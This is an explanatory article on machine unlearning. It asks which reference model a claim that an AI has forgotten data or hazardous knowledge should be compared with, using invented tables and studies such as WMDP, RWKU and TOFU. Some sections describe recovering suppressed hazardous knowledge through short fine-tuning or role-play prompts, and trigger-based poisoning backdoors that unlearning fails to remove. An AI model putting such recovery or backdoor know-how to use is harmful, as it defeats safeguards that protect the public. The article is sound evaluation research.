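# The reference counterfactual in claims of knowledge removal

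## What a claim of knowledge removal compares a model with

A claim of knowledge removal is a statement that an AI model has forgotten some of its training data or no longer has some knowledge or skill. Developers have several reasons to make such claims. European privacy law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, publishers object to models trained on their articles and books, and some of what a model learns from the internet could help someone build a weapon.

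A developer might say that its language model no longer knows a hazardous topic, such as how to engineer dangerous viruses, because the model scored badly on a test of the topic. The meaning of that score depends on the comparison. It may be lower than the same model's score a month earlier, lower than the score of a model that never read certain papers on viruses, or about the same as the score of a model that never read anything on viruses. These are separate findings, because a model can score far lower than it once did and still know much more than a model that never read about the subject.

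A language model consists of a fixed program and a large set of numbers, called weights, that the program uses to predict the next piece of a text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Even the modest models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of hazardous biology knowledge, each have 6.9 billion weights and processed 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with answers. What a model learns about viruses is spread across the weights and mixed with everything else it learns. No index links a weight to the documents that shaped it, so nobody can delete a document from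 a trained model the way one deletes a file.

That leaves two ways to get a model without the knowledge. The developer can filter the text before pretraining, so that the model never trains on text about the topic, or change the weights of a finished model, which is called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the goal of unlearning as a model equivalent to one retrained on the same data minus the unwanted information, or at least one that behaves like it. The training data the developer wants to remove are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. A common unlearning procedure is a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights to make predictions worse on the forget set while keeping them about as good on the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set would be more direct, but it requires a whole pretraining run. Liu adds that finding everything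 to remove from a trillion tokens can be a lot of work.

In safety work, the forget set is often defined more loosely. Researchers usually start from a large model whose training data they do not control, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). They do not know which documents the model learned the hazardous material from, so they collect texts on the topic and apply unlearning to those. Some of these texts may never have been in the training data.

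According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes pointed to filtering pretraining data as a justification for releasing a model's weights openly. Whether the filtering worked matters because anyone can copy and fine-tune published weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that whether data curation or later training can reduce dangerous specialised knowledge is an active research question. A low test score is also weak support on its own. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest successful forgetting, but the researchers got a different picture when they changed the questions and used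 strategic prompts.

### The candidate comparisons

The reference model is the real or hypothetical model with which a removal claim compares the model under test. There are five main candidates, and some claims use no reference model.

- The original model is the trained model before anyone removed anything from it. A comparison with it shows how much the procedure changed, though not how much it should have changed. (The unlearned model is the original model after the procedure.)
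- The document-removed model is what the same training procedure produces, from scratch, without the listed documents. Formal definitions of unlearning mostly ask for a model that is statistically hard to tell apart from this one.
- The topic-removed model is a model trained from scratch without any data that somebody judged related to the unwanted knowledge, listed or not.
- The never-pretrained model has the same architecture as the others but random initial weights, and it has seen no pretraining data. It cannot read, let alone answer questions on virology.
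- The answer-swap counterfactual is the same training in a world where the fact in question had a different answer. The example that Deeb and Roger (2024) give in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Had the true year been 1949, complete removal should leave weights that do not predictably differ.
- A bare score threshold involves no second model. The developer picks a number and counts the knowledge as gone when accuracy falls below it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe that WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, measures unlearning by lower accuracy alone.

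People easily confuse the document-removed model with the topic-removed model, because both come from retraining with something left out. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy dataset of shapes. The original model classifies every shape correctly, and the forget set holds two circles and one star. The document-removed model, retrained without those three shapes, still gets the two circles right because the remaining data contain plenty of other circles. It gets the star wrong because few other stars are left to learn from. The topic-removed model, retrained without any circles or stars, gets all of both wrong. This last result is an assumption of the illustration, and real models may generalise from other shapes.

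The information in a text usually appears elsewhere in the training data too. Removing one virology paper leaves the review articles that cite it, the textbook chapter and the press coverage. Yoon and colleagues point out what this means for deletion requests. If duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources remain in the retain set, a retrained model may still give the answer, so a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it too. A developer who removes knowledge for safety reasons wants the model to be unable to answer the same question.

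### Five models on one test

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a test of four-choice questions on a hazardous topic, so blind guessing gets 25% right on average. The developer also has a second set of questions on the same topic that covers different facts. The developer tests five models, gives each the same short fine-tuning on the second set, including its answers, and then repeats the test. No model sees the answers to the test itself. The answer-swap counterfactual has no row because it concerns one fact at a time.

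| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Unlearned | 32% | 66% | +34 |
| Document-removed | 64% | 67% | +3 |
| Topic-removed | 34% | 42% | +8 |
| Never-pretrained | 25% | 26% | +1 |

Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores 32%, the topic-removed model 34%, and the document-removed model 64%. These scores support the developer's claim if it was that the unlearned model has as little knowledge of the topic as a model never trained on it. They are evidence against the claim if it was that the model is as it would have been without the listed documents, because the document-removed model scores twice as high.

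After the fine-tuning, the unlearned model gets 66% on the same questions with the same scoring, one point below the document-removed model and 24 points above the topic-removed one. This reverses both verdicts. The developer who claimed that the model was ignorant of the topic is now badly wrong, and the developer who claimed only to have undone the effect of some documents now looks right.

The most likely explanation for such a pattern is that unlearning left most of the knowledge in the weights but made it hard to access, and that a little fine-tuning on related questions restored access. The topic-removed model provides evidence for this explanation. It had no knowledge of the topic to recover, so its 8-point gain roughly measures what the fine-tuning itself teaches, such as the format of the questions, the habits of their writers, and perhaps some general background. The unlearned model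 gained 34 points, which leaves 26 to explain. Retained knowledge of the tested facts is the obvious candidate, though probably not the only one. An unlearned model may also have kept the field's vocabulary, which would help it learn faster from the fine-tuning questions than a model that had never seen those words.

The 66% does not support the claim about documents, because a model equivalent to the document-removed one would match it in both columns and gain about 3 points from the fine-tuning. So neither claim fits the whole table. For someone who asked for certain documents to be deleted, the problem is that the procedure also suppressed much else, including answers the model could have learned from sources nobody objected to. Someone worried about misuse has a different problem, which is that a short fine-tuning brings the model 24 points above one that never studied the topic. The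 64% matters to that person too, because even perfect retraining from scratch without the listed documents would produce a model that answers nearly two thirds of the hazardous questions.

A bare threshold cannot distinguish a model that recovered something from one that learned something new. Suppose the developer had instead declared the knowledge removed at any score below 35%. The unlearned model would pass before the fine-tuning and fail after it, which seems right. The topic-removed model would also pass before and fail after, with scores of 34% and 42%, although it never had the knowledge.

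A score of 25% is also an unreliable baseline for no knowledge, because a model can score higher without knowing the topic. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the biology part of WMDP, which is also a four-choice test. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, and kept 868. A topic-removed model that scores 34% may know nothing about the topic and just be good at multiple choice. Lower scores are not always better, either. Yoon and colleagues note that a model that refuses every question can get an ideal score on some measures of forgetting while behaving nothing like a retrained model.

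The original model is a poor baseline for judging whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Compared with the original, unlearning first looks like a large success, with a drop from 70% to 32%, and then like a near-total failure, because after fine-tuning the unlearned model reaches 66% and the original 72%. Both descriptions are accurate. But the document-removed model, which had no hidden knowledge to recover, also reaches 67% after fine-tuning. Ending up close to the original is therefore no proof that a procedure hid knowledge. Judging that also requires knowing how a model trained without the data scores after fine-tuning.

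Fine-tuning improves the never-pretrained model by only one point, which indicates that it is too short to build the needed skills from nothing. That makes the never-pretrained model useful for distinguishing elicitation, which brings out what a model already has, from teaching, which gives it something it lacked. But it would be an unreasonable target for removal. Even the topic-removed model scores 9 points above it before any fine-tuning, and closing that gap might require removing the model's ability to read.

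### Real counterparts

Deeb and Roger published a test close to the one in the unlearned row. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some facts and tested them on others, chosen so that knowing the first set gives practically no help in guessing the second. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, with every unlearning method they tried that left the models' other abilities largely intact.

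O'Brien and colleagues trained models similar to the one in the topic-removed row. They filtered hazardous biology out of the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The two studies used different models and fine-tuning data, so their results can't be combined in one table, but they suggest that the kind of contrast in the invented figures, 66% and 42%, is plausible.

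A newer result shows how much the meaning of "recovered" depends on the comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of protein sequences with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on sequences from the removed viral families, and counted performance as recovered once it matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. This took only about $80 of computing even for the largest models. That is bad news for developers who hope filtering will keep published weights safe, but it is not evidence that the filtered weights already contained the knowledge, because the fine-tuning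 supplied the missing data. Deeb and Roger's models, by contrast, had to produce facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

All five models exist in the invented table, but a real developer who has run an unlearning procedure has only the first two. The developer can easily make a never-pretrained model by drawing random weights. The document-removed and topic-removed models, which the verdict depended on, each require a separate pretraining run. Guessing how they would behave is a poor substitute for training them. Liu asks what a language model should think Joe Biden is, if not a politician. A model that had never read about him might guess at random or be confidently wrong, and two equally plausible guesses about the missing model can lead to very different measurements of how well the unlearning worked.

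When developers filter training data, the model missing from the comparison can be the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues describe this problem with Evo 2, a genome model. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (including animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the capability lost to filtering they restored.

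## Stating what is to be removed and choosing the comparison

Before measuring anything, a developer can work out which comparison it needs by deciding what it claims to have removed. "The model has forgotten this" can mean four different things.

- The influence claim is that listed data no longer affect the model. Training on certain documents changed the weights, and the developer has undone that change. The comparison is with the document-removed model.
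- The information claim is that a fact is no longer in the weights, whichever documents it came from. For a single fact, the answer-swap counterfactual expresses this.
- The capability claim is that the model can no longer do something, such as help a novice rescue a failed virus culture, even if the problem appears in no training document. The comparison is with the topic-removed model.
- The output claim is that some content no longer appears when people use the model. This needs no second model, only a set of prompts and a rule for what counts as a failure.

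A claim of removal can concern a model's outputs, the information in its weights, or the influence of particular training data, and one of these claims can be true while others are false. A filter that blocks a phone number makes the output claim true but leaves the number in the weights. Retraining without a leaked phone list makes the influence claim true, but the model may still have learned the same number from an old directory.

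### A narrow meaning for "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use "machine unlearning" for the influence claim only. Their definition compares distributions of models, because training involves chance and the same data can produce many slightly different models. Let U be the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure produces, and T(R) the distribution that training from scratch on the retain set R produces. Unlearning is exact if, for every training set and every forget set,

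U = T(R)

and approximate if

Dist(U, T(R)) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of distance and τ is the tolerance. Dist can compare the weights themselves or the answers to a chosen set of prompts. A lot depends on this choice, since two models can agree on every question about the forget set and differ elsewhere, and the definition leaves it open. The other side of the comparison is fixed: it is always a model trained on R. Removing too much is therefore as much a failure as removing too little.

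Triantafillou and colleagues also want to split the term, but they assign the words differently. They call removal "untraining" when it is measured against the document-removed model, because training fits a model to particular examples. They call it "unlearning" when it is measured against the topic-removed model, because learning means generalising beyond the examples. The two groups therefore use "unlearning" for different claims, so readers have to check which reference model a paper uses.

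If the forget set holds twenty ordinary chemistry lectures out of thousands, correct untraining may change almost nothing, while correct unlearning in this second sense removes the model's knowledge of chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that tests for one goal don't work for the other. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. If the attack fails on the twenty lectures, that supports the claim that their influence was removed, but the model may still know everything in the other lectures.

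### What the other methods aim at

Yoon and colleagues sort the other methods called unlearning into five overlapping classes. To see how the classes differ, suppose a model correctly gives Lisbon as a novelist's birthplace and a developer wants the answer gone.

- Output suppression lowers the probability of the unwanted text. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. It changes the weights to reduce the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and yₜ is the token at position t of the answer. The model stops writing "Lisbon" but may write "the Portuguese capital". Triantafillou and colleagues recount a study that found this kind of shift to paraphrases.
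- Internal obfuscation scrambles the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or trains it to give every token the same probability. The reply is then close to noise.
- Knowledge editing trains in a replacement, so that the model answers "Porto", and penalises changes to its answers on unrelated questions.
- Behavioural refusal trains the model to reply that it does not know.
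- Inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone and filters or alters the questions or answers. Without the filter, the model answers "Lisbon" again.

A document-removed model might do none of this. If an encyclopaedia entry on the novelist stayed in the retain set, the model would probably answer "Lisbon". Otherwise it might guess Madrid with some confidence. Each of the five classes is designed to produce a kind of reply that the developer picked in advance, so nothing steers the model towards what retraining would have produced. The methods might still come close to that result in practice. For example, a developer could run gradient ascent and stop where the result best matches a retrained model. TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks that include a retrained model, make it possible to measure whether this works.

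### Skills that outlast the examples

An output claim is least informative about influence when the forget set taught the model something general. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill or behaviour that the model gained from training on the forget set and that extends beyond its examples. In one of their cases, a developer trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, without having that company's permission to use them, and later has to make its own model unlearn them. If the developer made the model refuse every problem in the dataset, the model would pass a test made of those problems but still be better at mathematics than it was before training on the solutions.

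Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solved 40% of new problems before it trained on the solutions and 60% afterwards, with no other training in between. Once the influence of the solutions is removed, it should solve about 40% again. Yoon and colleagues accept this result, though they admit it is often uncomfortable. A method designed to keep the extra 20 points may be useful, but in their terms it is not unlearning. The same rule can also favour the developer. If the solutions were a small part of a training set with plenty of other mathematics, a model retrained without them might also reach 60%, in which case the original model should keep the skill after unlearning.

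Common measures of forgetting often miss what a model keeps beyond the listed text. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) paired each forget set with a companion set of texts that are worded very differently but that a model predicts better after training on the forget set. They applied two unlearning methods to three language models, targeting a fantasy novel, toxic comments and texts on biological weapons, and computed seven standard measures on both sets. In 61.1% of cases, the two sets' averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, mostly because the companion texts looked less forgotten. The measures could also indicate that a novel was forgotten while showing no notable forgetting of fan fiction based on it.

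Jia and colleagues did not compare their models with a retrained one because they thought retraining would take too many resources. A model trained without the novel might also predict the fan fiction fairly well if it had been trained on other fan fiction. The results are therefore good evidence that the measures don't detect derived knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much of it the methods should have removed.

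Data poisoning is a cleaner case because the developer does not want to keep the derived capability. An attacker adds samples to the training data that teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as giving a wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on forget sets that consisted entirely of poisoned samples. The methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several types of attack and model. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

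Retraining also fails when the developer has found only part of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), manipulating just 1% of the training data did damage that retraining could not undo, even when the researchers left out 80% of the manipulated samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the unidentified poison puts the trigger back into the new model. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, did remove one kind of poisoning with only 10% of the manipulated samples known. (Schoepf and Foster's refinement of it cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.) An approximate method thus removed something that exact retraining can leave in place. It did what the model's owner wanted, but it removed too much when judged against the document-removed model.

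### Two benchmarks without a retrained model

WMDP and RWKU, two widely used benchmarks, make no comparison with a retrained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so publishing them reveals little hazardous information. A good unlearning method lowers accuracy on these questions while preserving it on general tests such as MMLU, a broad academic exam. The paper's proposed method, CUT, lowered the accuracy of the language model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to random guessing. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

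Li and colleagues write that models with low scores likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, which is a capability claim. They concede that accuracy on questions does not show whether the knowledge has fully gone, and they ran two further checks. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that elicit an answer, using one question from each of two fields. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. These checks measure how hard it is to extract the knowledge by particular methods, but they do not show what a model trained without the material would score.

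That gap also makes the side effects hard to judge. CUT greatly lowered scores on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU, and Li and colleagues count this as removing too much. They may be right, but a topic-removed model might also be weak in introductory virology. Without such a model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss is excess.

CUT involves a kind of comparison. It takes the model's activations on a prompt that calls it a novice at, say, bioterrorism, subtracts those on a prompt that calls it an expert, and trains the model in the resulting direction. The target is therefore the original model prompted to act as a novice, which still has all its knowledge in its weights. RMU, the form of the method that Jia and colleagues tested, randomises the activations instead.

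*RWKU* (2024) uses 200 celebrities as targets and gives an unlearning method only the target's name and the original model. Jin, Cao and colleagues deliberately left out the forget set and the retain set. They argue that finding every training text behind a fact about a famous person is very hard, and that giving the model private data a second time could leak them. The main score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's reply, and lower is better. More than half of the 13,131 test prompts are designed to trick the model into answering, for example through role play. Unlearned models revealed more on these prompts and on fill-in-the-blank prompts than on plain questions.

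This is a demanding test of an output claim. Yoon and colleagues accordingly classify RWKU as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, and WMDP as a test of capability suppression. They add that a request to forget Stephen King, one of RWKU's targets, could mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. Anyone training a topic-removed model for RWKU would first have to decide which of these the request covers.

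Researchers still score both benchmarks this way. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures overlap with the RWKU reference answers on publicly available models.

### What retraining can and cannot remove

Adding a retrained model as a comparison would not settle every claim of knowledge removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and argues that neither can substitute for the other. Retraining removes discrete items, such as one photograph or one article. A concept like "Spiderman" is a pattern across many items, and a developer cannot leave it out of a dataset until somebody has decided which items belong to it. Leaving out every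 copyrighted picture of Spiderman still leaves photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Leaving out comics, spiders and the colours red and blue might remove the concept, but it would also remove much else. Researchers often call retraining the gold standard of unlearning, but Cooper and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks, partly because the result depends on which items somebody decides belong to the concept.

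Retraining also guarantees little about outputs. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data include personal photographs in which he appears, but no unlicensed copyrighted images of him. A model retrained without one person's records might still infer that person's state of health from data on similar people and a few details that a user supplies in the prompt. For hazardous knowledge, Cooper and colleagues point out that school chemistry contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without that subject.

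Specifying what to remove is mostly a problem for capability claims. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that in practice nobody may be able to specify every training example that shows a behaviour. They exclude very general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, for which there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Both papers accept that a developer can retrain a model without a concept once the concept's boundary is defined, but Cooper and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding a boundary that isn't arbitrary.

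### Objections to the retrained model as the standard

Many researchers would rather use the word "unlearning" for policy goals too. A company that wants its model to stop giving unsafe instructions wants it to forget them in the ordinary sense of the word, and methods for this often need no access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues support these goals but object to the guarantee that the word implies. Policies require decisions that the data does not determine. For example, two companies that want a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France could disagree about whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If they instead agree on a list of documents to remove, the document-removed model is the same for both. Somebody still has to draw up that list, but other people can check it.

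Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each came with its own guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues are more doubtful about a similar pair, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". They say it is unclear whether such labels refer to the procedure's input or its output.

A more practical objection is that if the harm comes from users seeing the content, a system that reliably withholds it has solved the problem. Yoon and colleagues agree, as long as controlling outputs is the whole aim. Cooper and colleagues suspect that in many cases the interested parties really care about controlling outputs. The objection seems right for a model that people can reach only through the developer's service, if the filters work. But anyone who downloads published weights can leave the filter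 off, and withholding content does not help someone who objects to the use of their data in the first place.

Retraining a frontier model is often too expensive, and the developer may lack good records of where its data came from. Yoon and colleagues reply that an easier goal should not be given the name of a harder one. A developer who cannot retrain should name the best available substitute and state what it fails to capture. The developer could retrain a smaller model, repeat only the fine-tuning stage if the forget set was used only there, or use the last version of the model saved before training on the forget set. This keeps the description accurate but leaves the developer with weaker evidence. For example, a small model may generalise less than a large one, and so appear to depend more on the deleted documents.

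Others doubt that a retrained model gives anyone what they want. It may still reproduce the fact from another source, and some retrained models even complete deleted text. If it lacks the fact, it may generate a false one, which doesn't help a person who complained about false statements. Yoon and colleagues answer that removing influence doesn't guarantee silence or accuracy, and that people who want those should ask for them separately. This is convincing for erasure requests, but it amounts more or less to conceding the objection for hazardous knowledge, where even a perfect match with the retrained model can leave the danger in place.

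### What people mean by forgetting

People who ask for removal probably do not have a reference model in mind. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, argue that "unlearning" and "forgetting" can refer to any of three conditions. In the first, the model never knew something, or has forgotten it so exactly that it might as well never have known it. In the second, the model has forgotten imperfectly, which is all that approximate methods offer. In the third, the model knows something but does not act on it. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, filters out exact matches to public code, but the model keeps what it learned from that code. For personal data, they compare this third condition to a state that records its citizens' whereabouts and promises never to use the records, where citizens could reasonably object to the records themselves.

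Aslam and colleagues also dispute that exact forgetting is infeasible. Stability AI retrained its image generator for Stable Diffusion 2.0 after removing explicit images from the training data, but it kept the work of artists who had objected. The company was therefore able to retrain and chose what to remove. But retraining once for a new version is very different from retraining after every complaint, so the example is better evidence about choices between versions than about individual requests.

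They advise developers to state which condition they aim for and to justify anything weaker than exact forgetting. This would help, but it would not fully identify the comparison. Aslam and colleagues imagine a man called Dorian, whom a few forum posts falsely accuse of fraud. The accusation appears nowhere else, so a model retrained without the posts would lose both their influence and the information. If thousands of pages repeated a claim, retraining without a few of them would remove only the influence of those few, and the developer would still have to say whether it meant to remove the influence or the information.

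### Matching the comparison to the purpose

How Europe's right to erasure applies to trained models is still under debate, according to Cooper and colleagues. The right covers a person's data, but it can be hard to list which data that includes. Family photographs, or pictures with the person in the background, might or might not count. Some requests concern outputs, as when the EU's Court of Justice required Google in 2019 to hide certain results from searches in member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

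Cooper and colleagues reject two uses of the document-removed model in copyright disputes. A company might argue that an artist's work did not cause a resemblance if a model retrained without it still produces a similar picture, but copies and derivative works may remain in the data. The artist might argue that the work did cause the resemblance if the output changes after retraining, but two models trained on identical data can give noticeably different outputs, so the change may be chance. Training several models with the work and several without it would reduce the second problem, but it would take several times the compute and do nothing about the copies.

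| Purpose | Main claim | Comparison needed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure request | Influence | Document-removed model | The person objects to the use of particular data. The model may keep what it could learn from other lawful sources. If the complaint is about what users see, the developer needs an output test as well. |
| Copyright | Output, or influence if the dispute is about training | The protected work itself for outputs; the document-removed model for use in training | A model can produce a close imitation without having trained on the original, so retraining does not settle whether an output infringes. |
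| Poisoned data | Capability (the planted behaviour) | A model trained without any of the poison, found or not | Retraining without only the identified samples can put the trigger back. |
| Hazardous knowledge | Capability | Topic-removed model | A document-removed model can learn the same material from the documents that remain. |
| Product policy | Output | The written policy, with the original model as a check on side effects | The company decides what its system should not say, whatever a retrained model would have said. |

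## Retraining without the listed documents

An influence claim is fully true only if the developer achieves exact unlearning, which means the unlearned models have the same distribution as document-removed models. D denotes the full training data, F the forget set, R the retain set and T the training procedure.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe an exact method called SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, points out that this saving in retraining disappears if the forget set is spread over all the shards, and that the combined model may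 be less useful than an ordinary one. SISA also changes the reference model, because its result matches what the sharded procedure would have produced from R, which may differ from an ordinary model trained on all of R at once.

Approximate unlearning allows some difference. The usual definition, which *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets out, comes from differential privacy, a standard for making sure that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Let u be a model from the unlearning procedure and r a model from retraining. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires

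Pr[u ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[r ∈ S] + δ

Pr[r ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[u ∈ S] + δ

S can stand for any property a model might have, such as completing a particular person's address correctly. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely the property can be after unlearning than after retraining, and vice versa. Delta (δ) allows a small additional difference in probability, which matters mostly for rare events. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, e^ε is about 1.105, so if 20% of retrained models complete the address, between 18.0% and 22.2% of unlearned models must do so. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) notes that setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. With ε = 3, a property that 1% of retrained models have could appear in 20% of unlearned ones, so a claim of (ε, δ)-unlearning means little without the values of ε and δ.

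Definitions also differ in what can serve as r. The competition used the original training algorithm, run on the data without F. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) allows any "certifying algorithm" that has no access to the forget set. This looser definition still guarantees that little of F's influence remains, but the comparison may no longer be with the document-removed model. A procedure that replaced every model with random weights would seem to qualify, so the developer has to show separately that the unlearned model is still useful.

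### Many possible retrained models

The standard is a distribution because training involves chance. Each run's seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Suppose ten models retrained with different seeds answer between 60% and 70% of questions about the forget set correctly. An unlearned model that answers 66% correctly is within that range, but a developer who had retrained only once and got 60% would report a gap of six percentage points.

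The original model also varies with the random seed used to train it, and this affects how well an unlearning method appears to work. Researchers often train one model and run the method on it several times. In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier with eleven seeds and found that this practice can give very unrepresentative results. The problem was worst for deterministic methods such as Selective Synaptic Dampening, which always produce the same unlearned model from the same starting model. Repeated runs on one model therefore show no variation, although the accuracy of these methods changed a lot from one trained model to another.

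A standard identity explains why more repeats don't help. If Z is a score, such as accuracy on the forget set, and s is the training seed, then

var(Z) = var(E[Z | s]) + E[var(Z | s)]

The first term is the variation between trained models. The second is the average variation between unlearning runs that start from the same model. Repeated runs on one model give information only about the second term, which is zero for a deterministic method. Lanyon and colleagues compared only one instance of each testing method per dataset, so their results show that a single seed can mislead, but not how often.

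### A world where the person never supplied the data

In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, the cryptographers Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) propose a different comparison for deletion requests. They compare a real world, in which a person sends data to a company and later asks the company to delete it, with an ideal world, in which the person never contacts the company. The company complies if its memory, taken together with everything other people have seen of its behaviour, has almost the same distribution in both worlds.

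This definition covers much more than a trained model. A company breaks the rule if it deletes a file but leaves a gap in its storage, because the gap preserves the file's size. Keeping a record of the deletion request also breaks the rule, because nobody makes a request in the ideal world. The company also cannot show the data to other users, because they would then have seen something that does not exist in the ideal world. Garg and colleagues contrast this with an earlier definition for machine learning, which covers only a database and the results computed from it.

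The difference matters when data spread. Suppose someone posts an accusation on a public forum, a second user copies it, and the first user then asks for erasure. Retraining a model without the first user's posts leaves the copy in the training data, whereas in the ideal world the accusation was never posted, so no copy exists. A public forum can't meet the ideal-world standard, because its purpose is to show people's posts to others.

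Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, therefore propose a weaker standard called deletion-as-control. In their ideal world the first user is absent, but everyone else sends the same messages as in the real one, so the second user's copy stays, as it does under retraining. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, had also tried to separate deletion from secrecy. Cohen and colleagues object that Godin and Lamontagne's definition would let a forum keep a post forever once somebody had read it.

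Deletion-as-control and retraining can still give opposite answers about a model. Suppose a company trains a model with differential privacy and then deletes the dataset. Cohen and colleagues show that the company can ignore later deletion requests and still satisfy deletion-as-control, because each person had almost no effect on the model. Even if everyone in the dataset asked for deletion, the company could keep using the model, whereas the retraining standard would require a model about as useless as one trained on no data.

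A developer who retrains without someone's files can therefore claim that those files no longer influence the model. But other people's reactions to the files may remain in the training data, so the developer cannot claim that the model is as it would have been if the person had never supplied them.

### Comparing the answers instead of the weights

Checking the formal definition directly would require estimating distributions over billions of weights, so researchers usually compare the models' outputs. They also need a reference model that is practical to train. The TOFU benchmark, which *TULIP* (2026) still uses, meets this need with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a language model on all the authors and another, the reference model, on all but the ones to be forgotten. Training the reference model takes little compute because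 only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, and pretraining should have taught neither copy anything about authors who don't exist.

TOFU's main measure of forgetting starts from a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = (average of p(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / p(right answer)^(1/length)

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, and length is the number of tokens in the answer. Taking the root keeps length alone from lowering an answer's score. The right answer is a paraphrase of the one in the training data. Suppose the original model gives it an adjusted probability of 0.6 and gives three wrong answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The wrong answers average 0.2, so the ratio is about 0.33. A retrained model that was never trained on text about the author might give 0.3 to the right answer and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.

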